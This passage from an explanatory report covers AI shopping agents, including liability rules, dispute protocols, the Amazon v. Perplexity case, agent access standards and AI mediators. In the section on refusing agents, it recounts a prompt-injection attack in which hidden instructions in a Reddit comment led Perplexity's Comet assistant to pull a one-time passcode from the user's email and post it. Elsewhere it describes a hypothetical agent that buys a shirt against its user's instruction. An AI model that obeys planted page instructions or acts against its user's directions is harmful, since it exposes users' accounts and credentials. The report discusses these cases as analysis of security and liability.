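The UK position is fairly clear when the seller's own agent makes the mistake. According to Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert*, the Competition and Markets Authority holds a retailer responsible if its AI agent breaks consumer law, even if another company designed the agent. Fines can reach 10% of the retailer's worldwide turnover. If the dealer's agent wrongly promises that the pump fits, the dealer can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software supplier. This doesn't settle who pays when the buyer's assistant makes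 the mistake.

Mondaq's *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction* predicts that losses of this sort will cause the first major legal conflicts over agent shopping. Its examples are mistaken purchases, unexpected renewals and agents that choose the wrong product. A company may know that its agent behaved sensibly and still be unable to prove that the user authorised the result.

### Cash machines and the burden of proof

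Banks and their customers had similar disputes over cash machines. *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), by the security engineer Ross Anderson, compares American banks with those in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. When an American customer denied making a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In the three European countries, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible without access to the bank's systems.

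Anderson found that European banks became careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security. American banks had to pay customers who reported fraud unless they could disprove the claim, so they spent their money on measures that reduced fraud. British banks could save money by refusing to believe customers who reported a fault. This explanation is persuasive, although the countries differed in many ways besides the burden of proof.

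UK law has since changed. A payment provider must now prove that the customer authorised a disputed payment, and its record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough. Under a similar rule for AI assistants, a valid AP2 mandate would count as evidence but wouldn't always settle the dispute. The shopper could still argue that the screen was misleading or that the assistant's maker had signed without asking. This would also make false claims easier, and merchants would pay for some of them unless the rule put the loss on the assistant's maker.

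### Private dispute procedures

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute hearings, introduced its Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 as one attempt to fill the gap. The association has far more experience with disputes than a payments committee does, but it also has an interest in more disputes going to arbitration.

In any such scheme, much depends on who chooses the forum and the terms. If the merchant or the assistant's maker writes them into a standard form, the buyer's agent may accept them in a fraction of a second, and the buyer may not learn of them until something goes wrong. American courts often enforce such clauses. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained about a $30.22 charge for sales tax on phones advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule that would have let them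 bring a class action despite their contract. Few people will arbitrate individually over $30, so a clause of this kind can leave buyers with the loss even if no rule assigns it to them.

Ben Stone of SwarmSync.AI bases his Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (*ADRP*, 2026) on the point that proof of an action isn't proof that the action satisfied the user. Software can check whether a signature is valid, whether an agent's authority had expired and whether the agent exceeded its limits, but it can't always tell whether a report is good enough or a room is suitable. Stone's procedure lets code settle the first kind of claim and sends the second to arbitrators, with AI panels for smaller cases. Code would settle the dispute over the shirt purchase if the mandate had included the instruction not to buy.

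Stone argues that specifications cause many disputes, and reports that about 40% of cases at Kleros, an online arbitration service, arise from ambiguous terms. Stone cites only the service's home page for this figure, so it deserves some caution. The general point doesn't depend on it, since unclear specifications also cause disputes in ordinary building work.

In a worked example from the April draft, a small business asks its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland. The agent books one in Portland, Maine, but the business meant Portland, Oregon. The request didn't name the state, and the order didn't include any checks. An arbitrator finds the terms ambiguous and returns $175 to the buyer, while the seller keeps $75.

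The buyer also paid a $25 fee to file the dispute and gets half of it back, so it loses $87.50 in total and still has no room in Oregon. Under the draft's fee table, a winning buyer should recover the whole fee, so the example seems to treat a buyer who got 70% of the money back as having lost. The draft has no formula that produces a 70/30 split. The seller supplied the room that the agent booked, and another arbitrator might reasonably have let it keep the full payment.

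Stone's defaults would decide many cases without an arbitrator. If the buyer doesn't object within a set period (72 hours in the draft's template), the seller gets the money. An agent can flag a problem, but only its principal can file a dispute. The deadline suits a seller that needs to be paid promptly, but it's hard on a small business buyer whose owner is away for a long weekend.

Under the April draft, the buyer automatically got a refund if the arbitrators missed their deadline. In the September draft, Stone recommended holding the money and appointing a new panel instead, although the parties may agree in advance on a refund or on payment to the seller. The stated reason is that an outage or an attack on the arbitration system shouldn't transfer anyone's money. The April rule protected buyers from delays, but it also gave dishonest buyers a reason to cause them. A table in the September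 draft still lists the automatic refund, so a developer could easily implement the old rule by mistake.

The buyer or seller that deploys an agent signs an arbitration mandate in advance, which names the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees. A random procedure picks the arbitrators for each case from that pool, so neither side can choose a friendly one, but in the first version SwarmSync decides who is in the pool. The scheme covers only business disputes in the United States, so neither the shirt buyer nor the dishwasher's owner could use it.

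Stone's proposal isn't an adopted standard. It is an internet draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and publication doesn't imply approval. Stone first submitted it as a candidate for the standards track, then resubmitted it as an independent, informational document. The current version, dated 4 September, expires on 8 March 2027 unless a new one replaces it. The April draft included a dissent from a contributor credited as EpistemicAuditor, who gave only a 25% chance that a typical mandate would contain enough checks for the system to work from.

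### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would impose some of the missing duties by law. It applies to agents that users authorise to deal with large online platforms (those with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month). An agent would have to keep real-time records of what it does for the user and supply them on request, except for records the user has told it to delete. This would give the user a right to evidence that AP2 doesn't provide.

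Under the draft, an agent could also pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the second agent would owe the user the same duties. If the shopper's assistant handed the shirt search to a specialist fashion agent, the specialist would also have to follow the instruction not to buy. The current version of AP2 does not cover this kind of delegation.

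Buying the shirt would breach the draft, which bars an agent from acting against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. Companies couldn't remove these duties through their terms of service or by getting the user's consent. The draft would make an agent's maker answerable to the Federal Trade Commission for a pattern of violations, which a single mistaken purchase might not establish.

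The bill would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify open protocols, or develop model standards, for proving that a user delegated authority and for keeping records that others can audit. Luitel points out that the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies in a transaction. The assistant's maker could keep perfect records and still have no way to connect them with the retailer's. NIST has started its own work on agent identity, but in the February concept paper it proposes to begin with agents inside organisations, so agents that shop at other companies would come later, if at all.

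According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill also has no rule for dividing losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and agent providers when an agent acts without authorisation, and it does not settle when an agent can legally commit its user to a contract. The firm gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. Even if the records showed every step the agent took, the user and the hotel could still disagree about who should pay.

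Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went first to the Commerce Committee. It hasn't become law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Senators were still debating liability at a hearing on 30 September, where Josh Hawley promoted a separate plan to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. A law about attacks might not cover unwanted purchases, such as a shirt.

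## Which agents a marketplace admits and on what terms

The owner's assistant can follow every rule in A2A and UCP and still fail to buy anything from a particular site. A protocol determines how an agent makes a request, but a site's terms of service, the contract people accept by using the site, can forbid agents from making requests at all. Both protocols allow refusals. An A2A agent may reject a task without explaining why, and a UCP shop may turn away an assistant even if its signature is valid.

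eBay's terms show what this can mean for a buyer. Suppose the dishwasher is old and the only suitable pump is a second-hand one on eBay. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has barred "buy-for-me agents" and "LLM-driven bots" that don't have its prior permission. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind most assistants.) The same clause names any process that places orders without human review. The owner will have to buy the pump by hand, and perhaps find it by hand as well, since the clause restricts automated access in general. A better protocol wouldn't help, because eBay's objection isn't to the format of the assistant's messages.

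### Amazon's rules for visiting agents

Amazon first blocked outside bots and later wrote terms for agents. On 21 August 2025 it blocked AI bots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Huawei, according to PPC Land. It did this in its robots.txt file, which websites use to list the automated visitors they want to stay away. Obeying the file is voluntary, and an assistant working inside a shopper's own browser may never check it.

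Amazon's Agent Policy, in force since 4 March 2026, is backed by its contract with sellers, the Business Solutions Agreement. In a notice to sellers, Amazon requires agents to identify themselves as automated systems, comply with the policy at all times, and stop using Amazon's services if Amazon asks. Amazon may also restrict their access in some circumstances. The policy covers any "automated software or AI agents", according to PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline*. On a plain reading, that includes an old repricing program as well as a language model that writes product descriptions.

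Shoppers have a separate contract with Amazon, the Conditions of Use. It includes a clause that lets Amazon limit or block agents by technical or other means, according to the *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms.

Asking agents to identify themselves is reasonable. It helps a fraud team trace a suspicious order, and it lets a shop offer agents a faster option than web pages built for people. But Amazon can refuse only the agents it recognises, so a developer whose assistant identifies itself gives up its best protection against exclusion without gaining a right of access.

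Amazon's contracts determine which agents may use its store. Amazon also has a seat on UCP's council, where it votes on how agents talk to shops. It can do both because a seat on the council doesn't oblige a company to admit any agent.

Amazon requires outside agents to meet its conditions before they enter its store, which is hard to reconcile with how it uses its own agent elsewhere. Its Buy for Me feature buys goods from other brands' websites for Amazon customers, and PPC Land reports that it has grown from 65,000 products to more than half a million. In January 2026 several small shops complained that Amazon had listed their products this way without asking. Amazon replied that they could opt out by email, so they had to object after their products were already listed.

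### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal test so far concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. When the user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next.

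Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an assistant that shops on Amazon's site for customers. Amazon said that it had told Perplexity to stop, and that Perplexity had disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. It argued that a company that shops on someone else's site needs the site's permission as well as the customer's, and pointed to food delivery apps, which work with the restaurants whose meals they deliver. Perplexity argued that the assistant acts for the customer and therefore has the same permissions as the customer.

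In March 2026, district court judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the order on 4 August.

The appeal depended on the meaning of "access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and that this caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The district court had accepted that Amazon suffered such a loss. The appeals court held that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all. It treated the assistant as a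 tool, so the user was the one accessing the site. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but the court didn't count this as entering Amazon's servers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

The court drew on a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and three other organisations explained that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Mozilla also makes a browser, so it has an obvious interest in the result. If a browser feature needed permission from every site it worked on, ad blockers and password managers might need permission too.

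The court found that the visitor was the customer, who already had an account, so it didn't decide whether a customer's permission overrides a site's refusal. An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), did address that question. A company gathered people's social media accounts in one place with their consent, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held the company liable, comparing it to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and goes to the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can throw that person out even though the friend agreed to the visit. Amazon relied on this case, but the 2026 panel decided that neither side's precedents closely matched the case before it.

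A court could well rule against an assistant that opens Amazon's pages on its maker's servers, because it looks more like Power Ventures, which contacted Facebook from its own servers, than like Comet. Whether an assistant could lawfully buy the same pump for the same owner might then depend on which computer loaded the page, and few shoppers would know which one their assistant used.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case has returned to the district court, and the final judgment could still favor either company.

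Amazon can still use technical measures to detect and block agents, and it can still enforce its terms of service. The ruling concerns only two laws and agents that run on the shopper's machine, so the subtitle of Rijo's article, which describes agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar", is broader than the decision. If Amazon enforces its terms instead, the easiest target may be the shopper, who has agreed to them. Amazon could suspend the shopper's account, cutting off access to their order history and any subscriptions, because of how Perplexity built its browser.

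### Reasons to refuse an agent, and reasons to admit it

Security is the best argument for letting sites refuse agents. An assistant that is signed in to someone's accounts can do serious damage if a malicious page misleads it. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise the page. Its assistant followed the hidden instructions, found a one-time passcode in the user's email and posted it in a reply. Perplexity said it had fixed the flaw, but language models in general remain vulnerable to such attacks. The user would suffer first, though a shop would probably have to deal with the fraudulent orders.

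Sites also complain about the load on their servers. eBay won an early case on this in 2000 against Bidder's Edge, a company that searched several auction sites so that people could compare listings. Its software visited eBay about 100,000 times a day, which was only around 1.5% of eBay's traffic, but the judge reasoned that other companies would copy Bidder's Edge if it won. More recently, PPC Land cited data from the analytics firm Botify showing that AI bot traffic to retail sites rose 5.4 times during 2025, and a report that OpenAI's systems crawl retail sites 198 times for every visitor they send.

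Those figures are weak evidence about shopping assistants, however. A crawler that copies an entire catalogue costs a shop money and may bring no customers. An assistant that looks at six pumps and buys one may use less of the shop's capacity than the person it shops for would have. Limiting how many pages any visitor can request would deal with the crawler and hardly affect the assistant.

Amazon's complaint that Comet made shopping and customer service significantly worse is more specific to agents. An assistant might miss a cheaper delivery option or order the wrong size, and the customer would then ask Amazon for a refund. Since the merchant usually bears such losses first, it has a fair claim to some say over which agents place orders, although Amazon doesn't ban people for ordering the wrong size.

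Agent makers and consumer advocates mainly argue that shoppers should be able to choose who helps them. The appeals court gave this some weight, writing that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). A disabled shopper who struggles with Amazon's pages has a particularly strong reason to use an outside assistant, as does anyone who wants a comparison that includes other stores.

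Amazon's motives are harder to judge because it has a competing assistant, Rufus, which by Amazon's count reached 300 million users in 2025 and brought in $12 billion of extra sales. Amazon also earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and an assistant that ignores sponsored products makes that advertising less valuable. Perplexity accused Amazon of wanting to keep people in front of its adverts. Perplexity also has a commercial interest, and it could one day sell recommendations of its own.

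The security and fraud arguments justify conditions on what agents do, such as confirming a purchase with the user or staying under a request limit, but they don't justify excluding an agent because a competitor made it. One way to tell whether a condition addresses security or fraud rather than shutting out competitors is to check whether the site's own agent has to meet it too. Amazon could reasonably refuse an assistant that leaks passcodes. It would have more trouble justifying a ban on a careful outside agent that did on Amazon what its own Buy for Me does on other companies' sites.

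### The Personal Agent Protocol

Sierra and Meta's Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, gives sites an option between blocking an agent and letting it do anything its user can. Sierra sells customer-service agents to companies, and Meta makes a personal agent called Muse. Sierra announced the project on 6 October 2026 and published a draft three days later. Version 1.0 followed in mid-November.

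A hotel could use the protocol to let any agent search for rooms, but show reservations only after the user signs in and require the user's approval for each booking. The hotel would publish these rules in a file at a fixed address on its website, much as an A2A agent publishes its card.

The dishwasher owner's assistant would begin as a guest. It could check stock or the returns policy without signing in (Dina, 2026, *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*). If the assistant needed the owner's account, the owner would normally sign in on the dealer's page and choose how much access to grant. The dealer could also let the assistant sign in with the owner's email and password.

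In draft 0.1 of the Personal Agent Protocol, the owner could let the assistant view the account, make changes, or both. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, called this "the whole menu for now". Version 1.0 lets each company write its own list of permissions. The specification's example, reproduced in PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), has separate permissions for seeing orders, changing orders, managing saved addresses and using the website while signed in. It also marks which permissions involve personal data or allow changes that can't be undone.

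The table lists the main defaults. The permissions come from version 1.0. The other entries come from Dina's report and the Personal Agent Protocol's website, which describes draft 0.1.

| Matter | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a session | The agent is a guest | The user, by signing in |
| Choice of agents | The company decides which ones to allow | The company |
| Available permissions | Those on the company's list | The company writes the list; the user chooses from it |
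| Length of access after sign-in | No fixed end | The user or the company, by revoking it |
| Where the agent works | The website, data connections or company agent that the company offers | The company |
| Who is speaking in a conversation | Each side states whether it is a person or an AI | Neither side |

Starting as a guest protects the user's privacy, because the dealer doesn't need to know who is asking whether a pump is in stock. Signing in protects the user less, because an owner who signs in once to buy a pump could leave the assistant with access to the account for years. The owner doesn't have to sign in again for the next repair, but people rarely cancel permissions they no longer need. AP2's open mandates, by contrast, are short-lived.

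Version 1.0's custom permissions help users if companies divide them finely enough. With narrow permissions, the owner could let the assistant track the pump without showing it every saved address. But in the specification's example, a single permission covers returning items, exchanging them and changing bookings, so a customer who wanted help only with returns would have to grant all three.

A company can also refuse a particular agent before the user's choice or the question of permissions comes up. The protocol therefore wouldn't have settled the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, because Perplexity would still have needed Amazon's consent. It might have made the dispute less likely, since Amazon could have allowed Perplexity's Comet to search but not to buy.

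Some of the protocol's privacy features are better than what most shoppers have now. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software for the draft protocol. The software keeps passwords away from the language model and gives each company a different identifier for the same user, so a parts dealer and an airline can't match their records by identifier. But the company that runs the assistant can still see what its users do everywhere. Neely warns that such a company would learn patterns of demand that no single business can see, and could use them for targeted advertising or individual pricing.

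An extension that Charles's software supports gives users a further safeguard. The dealer proposes an exact action, such as a refund for one pump, and the assistant can confirm it only after the user approves that version. According to PyTorchKR, signed approvals and payments tied to them weren't ready for version 1.0. For now, a dispute over a purchase would still depend on other records, such as AP2's mandates.

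Sierra reports that every Shopify store publishes a Poppy file automatically and that Muse looks for one on every site it visits. As with UCP, Shopify has made the choice for its merchants. On 17 November PyTorchKR checked the files of three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury, and found that all four used version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0. An assistant built only for 1.0 couldn't use them. This is probably temporary, but it makes the number of published files an overestimate of how many sites an agent can deal with.

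Two early services, from Mercury and Turkish Airlines, follow the same protocol, but their terms differ because each company decides how much proof to demand. Mercury's customers can ask an agent to request a transfer, but Mercury sends the money only after the request passes the account's approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets an agent retrieve a booking with the reference number and the passenger's surname.

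### A legal right of entry

Neither the Ninth Circuit's ruling nor the Personal Agent Protocol requires a site to admit a well-behaved agent. Only a law could require this of every large platform. Warner's AI AGENT Act covers agents that deal with large platforms, which would include Amazon. Agents would have to follow the user's directions and keep records, which would address some of Amazon's complaints about recklessness. But these duties help shoppers only if platforms must deal with agents that meet them.

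Warner and two other senators proposed a duty of that kind for social media in 2019. Their ACCESS Act would have required the largest platforms to let users choose an outside agent, registered with the Federal Trade Commission, to manage their accounts. The agent would have owed duties to the user. Congress never passed the bill.

European banking law already sets terms for outside software's access to customers' accounts. Before 2018, budgeting apps often signed in to people's bank accounts with their passwords and copied what was on the page, much as Comet's assistant does on Amazon. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, an app's maker must instead hold a licence and identify itself to the bank, and the bank must give it access if the customer consents. The bank can refuse only for objective reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access, and it must report the refusal to its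 regulator.

A similar rule for marketplaces would let Amazon reject an assistant that leaked passcodes, but not one that merely competed with Rufus. But licensing takes time and money, which could keep out small developers and leave the market to companies like Google and OpenAI. Some licensed firms have also complained that banks gave them slow or unreliable connections, so a marketplace opposed to outside agents could comply with the rule and still make them frustrating to use.

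## What a neutral mediator agent would have to decide

After a shop admits an assistant, the assistant still has to agree on terms with the shop's agent. Each serves one side, while a mediator agent would serve neither. Participants at a meeting on AI agents raised the idea of "referee or judge agents" between parties, according to Consumer Reports' *Consumer Trust, Real-World Impact, Multi-Agent Systems*. People use such terms for agents with very different powers.

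| | Takes in | Does | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-between | Each side's private information and its limits on sharing | Checks whether a deal is possible | Only what each side permits |
| Proposer | Each side's account and often its priorities | Looks for a settlement | A proposal that either side can refuse |
| Arbitrator | Claims, evidence and the contract | Decides the dispute | A decision that binds both sides |

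In the pump sale, where the owner will pay up to £60 and the dealer will accept as little as £40, a go-between could tell the two sides that a deal is possible without revealing either limit, and leave them to agree on a price. A proposer would suggest a price, perhaps £50, and would need some reason to choose that over £57. An arbitrator would more likely come in later, if the wrong pump arrived and the dealer refused a refund.

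### Three deals and three defensible answers

Suppose a café is negotiating a yearly repair contract with the dealer. The price, the call-out time and the cost of parts are all negotiable, and a mediator has found three workable packages. The scores in the table show how much better each package is for each side than no contract.

| Deal | Café's gain | Dealer's gain | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
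|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 14 | 24 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 13 | 40 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 6 |

A mediator that maximises the sum of the two sides' gains proposes deal A, one that maximises the product proposes B, and one that maximises the smaller gain proposes C. Both sides prefer all three deals to no contract, so the mediator can't choose among them by looking for a deal that helps everyone, and somebody has to give it an objective.

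Choosing the deal with the highest sum makes most sense when one side can pay the other. If the points are pounds, the café could take A and pay the dealer £5, leaving each with £7, which is more than either gets under C. But someone has to order that payment, or the dealer gets only £2. Defenders of the sum can also argue that gains even out over many deals, but that won't happen if the same side keeps getting less.

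Maximising the smaller gain protects whichever side does worse, which is attractive when one side is weak or badly represented. It can also greatly reduce the two sides' combined gain. Moving from B to C takes 2 points from the café to give the dealer 1, and the rule would still choose C if B were worth 800 points to the café.

The product rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, who showed in 1950 that it alone meets four conditions. It never picks a deal when another would be better for both sides. It treats the two sides alike if their positions are alike. Its choice doesn't depend on the units either side uses to measure its gains. And removing a deal it didn't pick doesn't change its choice. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) notes that applied economists commonly assume real bargaining, for instance between firms and unions, ends in the deal Nash's rule predicts.

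The same paper criticises Nash's rule for violating the condition that a decision maker would randomise only between outcomes it liked equally. If two cafés with equal claims want the last pump, for example, the rule recommends a coin toss, although neither café is indifferent about who wins. Many people would still call that fair.

All three rules need numbers, and nobody can be sure one of the café's points is worth the same as one of the dealer's. Suppose the dealer's agent uses units a third the size and reports gains of 6, 15 and 18 for the same deals. The sum now favours C (24), and the smaller-gain rule now favours B (8). Nash's rule still picks B, because tripling one side's numbers triples every product.

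An agent can't gain under Nash's rule by inflating all its numbers, which is a strong reason to use the rule between agents that don't trust each other. But the rule ignores real differences in need. If every point mattered three times as much to the dealer, perhaps because the business was close to failing, the mediator would still propose B.

### The advantage of being able to wait

Each gain in the table is a gain over no deal, so it depends on what that side would do without one. Suppose another repair firm offers the café a contract worth 6 points. The café's gains from A, B and C fall to 6, 2 and 0, and the products become 12, 10 and 0. Nash's rule then picks A, the café's favourite.

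Suppose instead that the café has no other offer, its dishwasher has broken, and every day without a contract costs it money. Having no deal might then be 6 points worse for the café than before. Its gains rise to 18, 14 and 12, and the products become 36, 70 and 72. Nash's rule now selects C, the café's least favourite. The three packages are the same as before, but the café gets a worse result because it would lose more by not reaching a deal.

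A mediator can't ignore the alternatives, because a café with an outside offer worth 6 gains nothing from C and has no reason to accept it. Nash's rule may also predict well what hard bargaining would produce, but that is a weak argument for calling the result fair. A mediator could instead use the alternatives only to discard deals that one side would refuse, then choose among the rest by another rule. Either way, it would have trouble checking whether the rival repair firm's offer exists.

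### Mediators that the parties can refuse

In 2009 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz described a mediator that players are free to decline. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with AI agents in games including the prisoner's dilemma. Two car dealers deciding whether to share their repair records could face the same dilemma. If both share, each gains 2, and if neither does, each gains 1. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Whatever the other does, each dealer gains more by withholding its records, so both end up with 1.

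A mediator can change this by publishing its plan beforehand. If both dealers delegate the decision to the mediator, it shares both sets of records. If only one delegates, it withholds that dealer's records. This makes delegating safe, because the mediator never shares one dealer's records while the other might be withholding. A dealer that refuses to delegate gets at most 1 when the other delegates, so both do best by delegating, and each gains 2.

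Tewolde and colleagues ran six models through four games of this type, scoring results from 0 if everyone acted selfishly to 1 if everyone cooperated. In the mediator version, the agents proposed plans for the mediator and voted on which to use. The average score was 0.70 with a mediator and 0.07 with no help. Binding contracts, in which agents paid each other for cooperating, averaged 0.80. Results with a mediator varied by model, from 0.24 for GPT-4o to 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning. A mediator may therefore do little for someone whose assistant runs on a weak model.

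These games have an obvious cooperative outcome, so the mediator rarely has to choose whose gain matters more. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a mediator can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to the selfish result, but the proof doesn't determine which of those outcomes to choose. If the selfish result is having no contract, the mediator could sustain A, B or C.

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) proposes that mediators step in earlier, when people choose which agents to deploy. It mostly measures welfare as the sum of gains, "for simplicity", and mentions the product and equality as alternatives. In its main example, two firms choose bargaining agents, and one firm can add a tool that looks up market prices. If the platform allows the tool, each firm gets 3.90. If the platform bans it, the firm that never had the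 tool gets 4.62 and the other gets 3.85.

The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, which Madmon and Tennenholtz call an improvement, and the product rises too. But the smaller gain falls slightly and the equal split disappears, so a mediator that protected the worse-off firm would not ban the tool. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can create losers, and suggest that designers could require every change to leave nobody worse off, a requirement the ban would not meet.

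### Go-betweens that forget

Mediators could help most with information that loses its value once someone has seen it. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but has no need to pay after inspecting it. People can't "unknow" what they have read, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) puts it, but software won't retain the information if someone actually deletes its memory.

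*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, a simulated market for passages from research papers. Buyers' agents read the passages on offer and then forgot the ones they didn't buy. Agents running GPT-4 and Llama 2 bought only the best passage about 17–18% more often when they could read the passages than when they saw only titles. The increase for GPT-3.5 was about 5%. All three models, which are now very old, also favoured passages in certain positions on the list.

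In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose a stronger version for inventors and investors. Both sides' agents would run inside secure hardware, a sealed part of a computer whose contents outsiders can't read. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain. If they agree, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes everything. Real hardware can fail, so the proposal spreads the secret across several providers and protects it only up to a certain value, above which the providers might profit from colluding to steal it.

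The agents in this model split the value by Nash's rule, which again gives an advantage to whoever is able to wait. An inventor who could earn nothing alone gets half the invention's value, while one who could earn 60% of it alone gets 80%. The go-between stops the investor from stealing the idea but leaves the poorer inventor in a weaker bargaining position.

Agents also have to believe that the go-between is safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models answer an investor's questions about an invention, and a judge model scored how much each disclosed from 0 to 1. None of the agents ran in secure hardware. The researchers only varied what they told the agents, over 2,000 runs.

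| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It wasn't in secure hardware | 0.30 |
| It was in secure hardware | 0.45 |
| It was, and a security check passed | 0.47 |
| It was, but a security check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, but their responses to a passed check varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell sharply. In an earlier trial using the board game Diplomacy, agents with a go-between that forgets what it is told formed fewer and weaker alliances than agents without one. Even a perfectly secure go-between could therefore be useless to an inventor whose agent won't share information with it.

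Other agents may guess a secret that nobody disclosed. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) considers an agent buying health insurance with a private budget of $3,000. Even if the agent never mentions the budget, an insurer can infer it from the pattern of offers. Adding controlled randomness to the offers made such guesses 43–50% less accurate, and 90.4% of negotiations still succeeded. A go-between for the pump would need similar protection if it passed on offers, because hiding the £60 limit wouldn't be enough.

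### The Habermas Machine and an argument over a jersey

The best-known AI proposer, the Habermas Machine, works with political opinions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2024 and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write down their opinions on an issue. One language model drafts several group statements, and another predicts how strongly each participant would endorse each draft. The system uses these predictions to rank the drafts for each participant, then counts the rankings as votes in a simulated election. Participants criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

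The researchers tested the system on 5,734 UK residents in April and May 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants' views moved closer together than in unmediated discussions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, which is a modest advantage, and that the revised statements incorporated minority criticisms.

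*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also summarises two critiques from 2025. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which doesn't make consensus the goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández argues that the optimisation target, the training data and the method of combining opinions all contain a view of what deliberation is for. For example, a different voting rule in the simulated election could pick a different statement from the same opinions.

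*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler et al., 2026) presents the original results as evidence that the machine is fair and effective, and asks whether such systems could ease the trade-off between broad participation, serious deliberation and equal contributions. But participants still have to read and write, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes sending AI representatives to deliberate for them. A separate study, described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they already distrusted AI.

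A group statement also doesn't take money from anyone. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested something closer to a shopping dispute. A buyer claims to have received the wrong basketball jersey, the seller refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. People played the 164 sellers, and GPT-4o played every buyer. Each pair had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator, or no mediator.

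Disputants failed to agree in 47% of cases with the AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator. These differences were too small to rule out chance. Sellers expressed less anger, fear and sadness after the AI mediator's messages, according to another language model's scores. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides had very different priorities, and so more to trade, pairs with the AI mediator seemed to reach more valuable deals, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

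Hale and Gratch measured the value of a deal by adding the two sides' points. To make the sides comparable, they gave each one 100 points to spread over the issues, so the whole dispute counts equally for both. This is reasonable for a role-play, but in a real case the refund might be a week's food for the buyer and negligible for the seller. Both kinds of mediator could also see each side's priorities, which real disputants might not want to reveal.

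### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

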